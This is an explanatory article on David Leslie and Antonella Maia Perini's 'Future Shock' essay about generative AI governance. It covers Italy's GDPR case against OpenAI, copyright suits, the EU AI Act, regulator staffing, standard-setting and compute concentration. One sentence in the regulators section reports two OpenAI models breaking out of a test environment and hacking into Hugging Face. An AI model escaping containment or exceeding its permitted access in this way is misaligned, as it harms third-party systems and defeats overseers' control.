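# David Leslie and Antonella Maia Perini's "Future Shock" essay on generative AI governance

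## What the essay is and what it argues

David Leslie and Antonella Maia Perini argue in *Future Shock* that the rapid commercial release of generative artificial intelligence (AI) set off an international crisis of AI policy and governance. Their essay appeared in May 2024 in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, an MIT Press journal. Generative AI systems produce content such as text, code, images, music and video (*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, 2024). The best known is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Most of these products run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or its customers then adapt to many uses. European Union law calls these general-purpose AI models. The same model can run a chatbot, a search engine and a hospital's note-taking software, so a fault in it can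 affect all of them.

Leslie and Perini both worked at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Leslie as director of ethics and responsible innovation research and Perini as a research associate. Leslie was also a professor at Queen Mary University of London. Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide to the responsible design and use of AI in the public sector, came out more than three years before ChatGPT. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory workbook from the institute, cites earlier work that Leslie and Perini wrote with other colleagues. Their claim that years of such effort did not prevent a crisis is therefore partly about their own field.

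Leslie also co-edited the special issue that carried the essay. The other two editors were the computer scientists Francine Berman and Ralf Herbrich, according to the journal's podcast episode on the issue, Harvard Data Science Review's *Future Shock* (2024). Leslie and Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician and the journal's founding editor, wrote the opening editorial, *Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution* (2024). The editors had discussed their questions at an online panel on 14 December 2023. Meng and Berman (2024), in *Future Shock*, say the panel was to ask how far the new models exposed society to "dangers of future shock", and how the "hasty industrialization" of the technology was affecting law, politics and the economy. The haste was a premise of both the panel and the essay, but the extent of the danger was an open question for the panel.

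The issue also has a Policy Forum, a collection of short opinion pieces and policy analyses that Leslie co-edited. Its contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Pakistani digital-rights researcher Shmyla Khan, according to *Future Shock*, Queen Mary University of London's account of the launch. Perini spoke at the launch, which the university hosted on 20 June 2024. Bengio called for international treaties under which companies would develop only safe systems. Nicola Solomon, who chaired the Creators' Rights Alliance, complained that companies had taken creative work without proper payment. These are very different worries with different remedies, though Leslie and Perini treat public concern as a single rising force.

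### Toffler's term and its new use

The essay's title comes from Alvin Toffler, an American journalist who coined "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article and spent the next five years expanding it into a book. Kirkus Reviews described it in July 1970 as the stress and disorientation that individuals suffer under "too much change in too short a time". In the book, Toffler started from culture shock, the bewilderment of a traveller in a country where familiar cues no longer work and a "yes" may mean "no". People in future shock feel this way at home, because their own culture has changed so fast that it has become foreign to them. Toffler called this disorientation from "the premature arrival of the future".

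Toffler meant this almost medically. *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015), a futurist's review, quotes the book's thesis that there are "discoverable limits" to the change a person can absorb. Toffler held that change beyond those limits overloads the body's capacity to adapt and the person's capacity to decide, with symptoms that range from anxiety to apathy and withdrawal. The reviewer doubts this and thinks people have proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast. In a critical overview, Slaughter (2001) places the thesis within the American futurism of its decade, but credits Toffler's work as one source of futures studies.

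Leslie and Perini apply Toffler's idea of future shock to the institutions that are supposed to govern technology. Queen Mary University of London, reporting the launch, described it in similar terms, as "a societal struggle to adapt to the breakneck pace of change". This use fits the idea's origins. Toffler recalled in 1994 that it grew out of time spent covering Congress, where the political system seemed blind to the technological changes around it. The half of his definition that concerns decisions also applies fairly easily to a parliament or a regulator.

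Toffler's idea of a limit applies less easily to institutions. If people have a limit on how much change they can take, nobody chose it. A regulator's limit depends on its budget, staff, legal powers and political support, all of which governments can raise or lower. Somebody is therefore answerable for institutional shock, and Leslie and Perini assign responsibility to both governments and companies. Much of what they describe is conduct, though Toffler's term suggests an affliction.

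### From readiness on paper to crisis

Leslie and Perini set out their argument in the introduction, which begins with the work on AI governance done before ChatGPT. People in industry, universities, government and civil society in many parts of the world had made concerted efforts to develop standards, policies and governance mechanisms for producing and using AI ethically, responsibly and equitably. Leslie's 2019 guide is one small example. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles the same year, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Someone looking at that record in mid-2022 might reasonably have expected governments to handle the next wave of AI fairly calmly. That is why Leslie and Perini think the crisis needs explaining, and why they call the earlier activities only "ostensibly supportive".

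By a crisis they mean a gap. On one side stands growing public concern about the hazards of releasing generative AI hastily and at industrial scale. On the other stands "the absence of effectual regulatory mechanisms and needed policy interventions" to deal with those hazards. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Before November 2022 many parties had worked for years on ways of governing AI.
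2. That work had not secured several things that societies need in order to manage rapid technological change.
3. A few large companies built ever larger models and hurried products based on them to the public, which created risks of a new scale and order.
4. Public concern about those risks grew, and governments had no effective rules or policies with which to answer it.
5. So there was a governance crisis, and the missing capacities and the new risks together produced it.

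Growing concern and missing rules amount to a crisis by definition, but the claim about causes needs an argument. The word "needed" in the definition also matters more than it seems to. A government that declines to regulate a harmless product has not failed, so the gap is a crisis only if the hazards are real enough to call for intervention.

Leslie and Perini give four reasons for the lack of readiness. Governments were not properly enforcing existing digital and data laws, such as those on intellectual property and data protection. Regulators lacked the capacity to deal with AI. The making of standards for "trustworthy AI" suffered from democratic deficits. This matters because such standards turn a broad principle like fairness into the concrete steps a company takes, so people excluded from drafting them have no say in what fairness comes to mean. Finally, companies practised ethics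 washing, professing ethical principles to avoid or delay binding rules, and states helped them by deregulating.

Evasion doesn't fit the title "Future Shock" well. A new technology may well overwhelm a regulator with no engineers, but a government that deregulates on purpose has made a decision, and would presumably make the same one if the technology were changing more slowly. Leslie and Perini can rightly answer that the decision still left the public unprotected when the products arrived, but that makes evasion more a cause of the damage than a symptom of shock.

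Leslie and Perini begin their account of the new risks with model scaling, the growth of a model's training data, size and computing power. They link this growth to risks inside the model itself. A training set can become so large that nobody can know what is in it. The model becomes too complex for people to trace why it gives a particular answer, and it may acquire capabilities its makers did not plan. The cost of computing also climbs steeply. None of these risks depends on machines that outthink people. In a separate paper on generative AI in the sciences, Leslie argues for a "deflationary understanding" of these systems and against "magical thinking" about artificial general intelligence.

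Industrial scaling, the rapid commercial release of generative AI to very large numbers of users, exposes the public to the faults that came with model scaling, which would harm few people if the models stayed in a laboratory. It also creates new possibilities for misuse and for effects that cascade from one part of society to another. Leslie and Perini count political, economic, cultural and ecological systems among those at risk.

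Leslie and Perini also discuss centralization, the concentration of data, computing power, skills and influence in a few companies and countries. They argue that a few corporations controlled the resources needed to build foundation models, and so had a disproportionate say in the direction and pace of development. These companies pursued market values, and the market rewarded speed. They describe scaling and centralization as both drivers and by-products of the generative AI revolution, which suggests a loop in which larger models cost more, fewer companies can pay for them, those companies set the pace, and their success gives them the means to build even larger models.

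The argument depends on both the lack of readiness and the new scale of risk. Enforcement was already weak and regulators thinly staffed before November 2022, so if these problems were enough to cause the crisis, it should have come years earlier, over social media or facial recognition. Scale alone would explain the timing but not why the preparatory work helped so little, since well-prepared institutions might have absorbed even a very sudden release. Toffler's overload has the same two parts, a load and a limit. Leslie and Perini's explanation therefore implies that readier institutions would have kept the gap small despite the haste, and that a slower release would have given even weak institutions a better chance.

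### Evidence for and against the causal claim

"Future Shock" is an interpretive essay, and Leslie and Perini fairly call their account a "broad-stroked picture". They assemble known developments into an explanation, without new data or a formal test that could distinguish it from competing ones. That is a respectable approach to such recent events, but it leaves the causal claim open.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check but the least conclusive. A sharp rise in public concern and legislative activity after November 2022 would show that the release of ChatGPT mattered, but not whether it mattered because of weak enforcement, corporate concentration or mere novelty.

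Comparing countries and regulators would tell us more about the claim about readiness, because they differed in their staff, powers and laws when the same products reached them within the same few months. If the better equipped ones acted sooner and more effectively, the claim would be much stronger. If they all struggled equally, a simpler explanation would be enough, namely that innovation outruns the capacity to regulate it, which Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) call the pacing problem in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*. That explanation doesn't depend on ethics washing or undemocratic standards. Currie and colleagues also reject the view that general legal principles suffice for AI, and call for rules specific to the technology. If they are right, even vigorous enforcement of existing law would have left much of the gap open, and the enforcement failures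 that Leslie and Perini stress would explain only part of it.

There is some outside support for the importance of readiness. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes from its case studies that governance created in a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring instead of building them from scratch. But the cases include the response to COVID-19 and norms for state conduct in cyberspace, so they apply to generative AI only by analogy. Chatham House also judged in March 2026 that international AI governance was "at risk of failure". It cited institutional weakness and the imbalance between public and private sectors, much as Leslie and Perini do, as well as rapid geopolitical change. However, Chatham House uses "crisis" to mean a future emergency that might finally make governments cooperate, while Leslie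 and Perini use it to mean an ongoing gap that had already opened.

Another objection is that the public concern was a poor guide to the actual danger. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, dismissed much of the alarm over generative AI as a "tech panic" and advised policymakers to put off new rules aimed at the technology until the panic passed. If that was right, the lack of rules was prudent and there was no crisis in the essay's sense. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, offers a subtler challenge, finding that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to a way of framing AI as a threat to humanity. On this account, the product releases still came first, but the way influential people described the danger also contributed to the sense of crisis, so the level of concern no longer reliably measures the hazard.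 Leslie and Perini's argument would be stronger if documented harms grew with use and fell outside regulators' reach, and weaker if such harms stayed rare while concern rose and fell with headlines.

Internal records showing that firms brought releases forward to beat competitors, over the objections of their own safety staff, would support the claim about haste and market pressure, while records of long testing and voluntary delay would weaken it. The claim about enforcement can be tested directly because data protection law was already in force across Europe when ChatGPT appeared. If a regulator used that law within months to make OpenAI change its conduct, that would show existing law was more effective than Leslie and Perini allow.

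## Existing law and the rush to regulate after ChatGPT

The first of Leslie and Perini's four reasons for the lack of readiness is weak enforcement of existing law. A company that doesn't expect to be stopped from collecting personal data and copyrighted work can train a model first and argue about legality later, when millions of people already use the product. Italy's data protection case against OpenAI is a fair test of this reasoning because a regulator did step in, four months after ChatGPT's release.

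### Italy's case against OpenAI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people how it uses the data and report breaches to the authorities. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the fault in the press, according to its later order against OpenAI, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban on several conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according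 to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante took much longer to punish OpenAI. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and announced a fine of €15 million that December. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", in the words of ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also faulted the company for not telling the regulator about the March 2023 breach, for launching without age checks and for never running the campaign the regulator had ordered that year.

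In Tribunale di Roma (2026), a single judge annulled the whole order on 18 March without examining any of these findings. She based her ruling on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority of the country where a company has its EU base oversees its cross-border processing. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. But in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante then sent Ireland the infringements it thought were continuing and kept those it thought were over. The judge rejected that distinction. She read an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, to mean that a case moves to the new lead authority at any time before a final decision, so the Garante had decided nine months too late.

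Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can take up the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that it will. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, since Ireland had no connection with conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, no authority can punish OpenAI for what it did during the launch. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU base, which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. DeepSeek could defeat every pending case by getting an EU subsidiary recognised a month before the first fine. The judgment is only a first-instance ruling, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are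 being gamed*. Unless a higher court overturns it, the judgment gives foreign companies a reason to launch first and set up in Europe afterwards.

So the law slowed companies down but failed to punish them. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations. Regulators have achieved more through pressure without fines. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. The same authority took the social network X to court over the training of its Grok chatbot, and X permanently stopped using the posts in question. The Garante has also continued to fine AI companies, though for small sums. In July 2026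 it fined the American operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

When Leslie and Perini published in May 2024, Italy's ban had already led to changes in ChatGPT, so the phrase "enforcement gaps" understated what existing law could do quickly. Later events have given their argument more support. A company has little reason to slow a release if it only has to fix the product afterward and pays nothing for the months before the fix.

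### Copyright in the courts

Copyright claims have led to larger payments. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That November a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised. Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI se pregătește pentru un proces cu miză uriașă*, reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI was asking a court in India to rule on the reach of that country's copyright law.

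A settlement of that size strongly suggests that existing law had some force. But both rulings came more than a year after the essay, and several years after the copying. Anthropic also paid for the piracy, not for training, so the American ruling gave authors no general right to refuse the use of their work for training. Leslie and Perini wanted enforcement to slow the release of the products. Private lawsuits can compensate people for an industry's past conduct, but here they did not delay those releases.

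### How foundation models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission agrees with the essay about the limits of older law. In *AI Act*, its public guide to the EU's main AI law, it states that existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. The Commission proposed that law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most others alone. Foundation models have no single use, so they did not fit this scheme.

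EU member states had begun adding provisions on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament added duties for foundation models to its version in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for letting developers regulate themselves. In December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model belongs to this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

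This history partly supports the warning that early rules target the wrong things. Expert drafters worked on AI for years and still produced a text with no provision for the technology that mattered most by the time the text became law. The computing threshold could also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. But legislators who already had a bill could amend it within about a year of ChatGPT's release, which would hardly have been possible if they had started from scratch.

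The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable and some of its substantive rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI".

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
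| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since August 2026 for new systems and since 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Added in July 2026; in force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
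| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed to August 2028 |
| Duty to support AI literacy among staff | Kept, in a weaker form |

### Regulators without enough staff or expertise

A regulator that cannot examine a model has to take the developer's word for what the model does. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "technical deficit": legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this is partly a regulated company's view of its regulators.)

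Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the legal powers it needs. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That may be enough to supervise a handful of leading developers if the companies supply good information, but an incident in July 2026 gave some reason for doubt. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Garante had likewise learned of the ChatGPT breach from the press three years earlier, so extra staff alone would probably not solve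 this problem.

National governments are further behind. They will do much of the work on high-risk systems, and each had to name a single contact point for market supervision by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of theirs. Leslie and Perini seem right on this part of the argument, and two years of warning changed little.

### Who writes the standards

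The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical specifications, and a company that follows these is presumed to comply with the law. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft the specifications. Yet deciding how much error is acceptable in a tool that screens job applicants, and for which groups of applicants, is a political choice as well as a technical one. Hadfield and Clark also describe this problem, using the term "democratic deficit" for cases where private actors make decisions about values that accountable public actors should make. *From technology to democracy* raises the same doubt about the AI Act's harmonised standards and voluntary codes, since both shape the values in the rules as well as the means of complying.

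General-purpose models depend on a code of practice instead. Independent experts wrote it in 2024 and 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Participation was open, but most affected people lacked the time and expertise that large developers could devote to it.

Unfinished standards also cause problems. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* points out that when no published specification exists, a company that certifies its own system ends up defining what the law requires, and the first court cases will probably refer back to what companies wrote. Delay also weakened the Act directly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that problems with the standards helped drive the postponement of the high-risk duties. Leslie and Perini object to who writes the standards, but in the EU it mattered at least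 as much that the standards were unfinished. Wider public participation, which they would presumably want, might have lengthened the delay.

### Ethics washing and deregulation

Ethics washing makes law look unnecessary, since a company can point to its principles and ethics board when legislators consider binding rules. *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, links such initiatives to gaps in regulation, which give companies economic and political reasons to write their own rules. One of its examples is Google, which published seven AI principles in 2018 and promised to keep its AI out of four areas, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Nobody could hold Google to that promise, whether or not the company meant it sincerely, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

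Deregulation by governments is easier to document. Chatham House describes President Trump's attempts to stop American states from regulating AI, and a European shift from safety towards "competitiveness", which it attributes to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. The Digital Omnibus only partly fits this description. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted to abolish companies' duty to promote AI literacy among their staff, but Parliament saved a softer version. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties for such systems begin will be exempt unless their design changes. But the Omnibus also added a ban on "nudifier" apps and gave the AI Office sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

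Other critics think that the EU deregulated too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. If Raposo is right, the delay postpones bad rules without fixing them. Either way, companies in late 2026 know when their duties begin but do not yet know the standards for meeting them.

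### Were effective rules really absent?

Leslie and Perini use "absence of effectual regulatory mechanisms" to mean an international absence, so rules outside Europe are also relevant. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They made providers responsible for their training data and output, and required security assessments of services that could sway public opinion.

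In May 2024, "absence" was too strong a word for China, where companies needed official clearance before they opened chatbots to the public. But those rules served censorship as well as safety, and did little for the people whose exposure worries Leslie and Perini. Their phrase was close to accurate for the EU and the United States. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval that month, but none of its duties applied yet, and the American executive order ended when the president who signed it left office.

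The phrase no longer describes the EU. When the rules on models became enforceable in August 2026, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said that this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Four months of enforcement are too few to tell whether the mechanisms are effectual. The Italian case suggests judging them by whether the AI Office's decisions stand up in court, as well as by whether companies change their products when it complains.

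### Could a crisis help?

Leslie and Perini see the crisis as a failure that better preparation might have prevented. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* takes almost the opposite view, that a crisis might make agreement possible. It argues that the obstacle is incentives rather than a lack of foresight. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty, while China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. According to the report, better summits and clearer principles will not change those incentives, but a disaster might, because it forces quick decisions and makes it harder for any government to block an agreement. The Chernobyl accident led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks.

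The ChatGPT episode offers this theory modest support at most. The alarm of 2023 probably helped get foundation models into the AI Act, but it brought no binding agreement between the United States and China. Chatham House can reply that alarm is not a disaster and that the harm from doing nothing was never great enough. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to test until a disaster happens. Chatham House also accepts that past crises have not reliably produced good governance, and it treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

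Its practical advice is therefore for governments to prepare in advance by drafting treaties they can adopt quickly, agreeing on "red lines" and giving their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. Leslie and Perini could accept all of that. The disagreement is about what preparation can achieve by itself. More staff at the AI Office and a better-drafted GDPR might have closed much of the gap inside Europe, but they would not have given the US or Chinese government a reason to accept limits on its own companies.

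## Scaling and the concentration of corporate power

If the American and Chinese governments will not limit their own companies, much depends on what those companies choose to do. Leslie and Perini argue that model scaling left those choices to the few corporations that could afford it, and that industrial scaling exposed everyone else to the results. They warn that this power could become even more concentrated "if left unchecked", and there are now two and a half more years of evidence on whether it has.

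### The ChatGPT rollout

ChatGPT's first months are a good test of this argument because many people tried to measure them. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), the Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Instagram took about two and a half years to reach that number.

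These numbers are less certain than their fame suggests. UBS relied on outside estimates of web traffic. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, put more trust in a press report of 30 million users, which came from two people who had seen the figures. Korzekwa (2023) writes in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that the claim of a million users in the first week seems to rest on one tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, and he thinks the game Pokémon GO grew faster. Even 30 million users in two months is a huge release for a product that few outsiders had examined. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. They also found faster growth in lower-income countries, few of which have a company that could build such a model.

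Industrial scaling happened much as Leslie and Perini describe it, but user numbers measure exposure, not harm. Nearly 80% of the conversations that Chatterji and colleagues classified were about practical guidance, finding information or writing.

The environmental effects are easier to see, at least locally. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and official projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes housing projects in London that waited for grid capacity where data centres were competing for it. Marciniak also describes a Chilean court that required the assessment of a data centre in Santiago to cover climate effects. Generative AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also do much other work.

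The cost figures support the argument better. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or almost two-hundredfold over six years. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. By July 2026 the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg, a commentator who charts data from the research group Epoch AI. Few universities could pay for one such run, even without the failed experiments that come before it.

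OpenAI could not pay for its models alone either. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in it by October 2024, most of that after ChatGPT's launch. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google put in $2.55 billion. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, obtained the contracts and described their terms in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's own cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". To varying degrees, the investors also got exclusive rights, a say in decisions and confidential information about the models, while building competing models themselves. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

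These deals support the claim that success strengthens companies that are already strong, though here those were cloud providers as much as AI developers. Microsoft had a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI, which had the famous product, was also a large cloud customer that would find it hard to leave.

### Market, infrastructure and agenda

Leslie and Perini write that a few corporations have "disproportionate influence on the direction and pace" of generative AI. The phrase combines market power, control of infrastructure, and power over the research and policy agenda, which do not always occur together.

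A company has market power when its customers have no better alternative, and it controls infrastructure when it owns the chips, data centres and cloud services that other developers need. In early 2023 OpenAI had about two-thirds of the market for model services and rented its computers from Microsoft. Marciniak argues that a choice of models can hide this dependence, because rival products may run on the same cloud or the same maker's chips. Marciniak calls the result "private governance", meaning that a company's contracts and technical decisions work like rules for people who cannot negotiate them. The danger is greatest when the service matters to social or economic life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. On this view, a company's size alone does not violate anyone's rights.

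Access to the best models is one of those private decisions. By late 2026 the leading laboratories were holding back some of their strongest models or limiting them to approved users. This is the opposite of a hasty release and may well protect the public, but the companies still decide who gets approved.

Agenda power is the hardest to measure. Most AI researchers receive or have received money from large technology companies, according to a survey of the field, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Universities without industrial computing power can study smaller models, but they cannot reproduce or check what a company claims about its largest model. Brookings, an American think tank, links this lack of resources to a shortage of good models built in the public interest. Companies therefore have a good deal of influence over which questions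 researchers have the resources to study, though none of this proves that funding changes what researchers conclude.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, shares much of this analysis but sees the same pattern in the automated decision systems that came before generative AI. If that is right, ChatGPT greatly enlarged an existing problem, and "new scale" describes the change better than "new order".

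### Competition among models, concentration in chips

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

By this measure, the market for model services has become much less concentrated since ChatGPT's launch. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, which is roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in eighteen months. The 2026 market is still highly concentrated under the agencies' current threshold, and four companies hold 81% of it. The paper classes it as only moderately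 concentrated because it uses a threshold that the agencies replaced in 2023.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) applied the same index to the inputs behind the models. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Layer, July 2026 | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
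| Use of leading models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

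The top two rows probably make the market look more open than it is. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between many companies' models, which is harder for an office whose software comes with one chatbot built in. The cloud figure covers cloud services of every kind. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies.

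Leslie and Perini's claim about infrastructure has therefore held up better than a claim about the market for models would have, though there is some competition in infrastructure too. One company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, but Google owns more computing power than anyone else and gets most of it from chips it designs itself.

Falling prices look like a stronger objection to the idea of entrenched power. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a fixed level of model performance has dropped by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. But *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also finds that a model that costs ten times as much to train sells for only about 2.7 times the price, because the developer spreads the training cost over more users. This benefits both customers and companies that already have a great many users.

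Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% between them, but their share was growing. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. It doubts that such rapid growth can last without an economic transformation.

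Anthropic's finances show how success pays for growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it used the money to sign large contracts for computing power, including one to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI. So the loop that Leslie and Perini warned about seems to exist. But it has not protected the early leader, OpenAI, which lost almost half its market share in three years while others in the leading group caught up.

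### Two countries

Leslie and Perini also say that geopolitical centralization made the shock worse. When Akimitsu counts the leading models by their developers' home country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, which is equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68.

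Chinese developers have done the most to weaken the American companies' dominance. Many of them publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. The best of these models are some months behind the leading American ones, which is close enough for many purposes. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter. A company in Brazil or Kenya now has an alternative to buying from Californian companies, although it still depends on American or Chinese developers for the next model.

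*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that without public computing power, only those who own the hardware can audit open-weight models. But if public computing power runs only closed models, whoever allocates access becomes the new gatekeeper. The paper proposes tying open weights and public computing power together, for instance in a cooperative that must offer open models.

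### Competition as the cause of haste

A critic could accept all these figures and still say that Leslie and Perini blame the wrong thing, because monopolists can take their time and these companies acted like frightened competitors. According to the press report that Willison cites, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. revolution is here* that ChatGPT's success was a "code red" for Google, which cut through its own procedures to release products faster.

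The later record points the same way. Akimitsu's sample contains 30 leading models from 2022, 121 from 2023 and more than 160 from each of the next two years. The number stayed high while the market for model services became less concentrated, so one company's dominance cannot have been what kept the releases coming. (A count of models does not tell us how carefully anyone tested them.)

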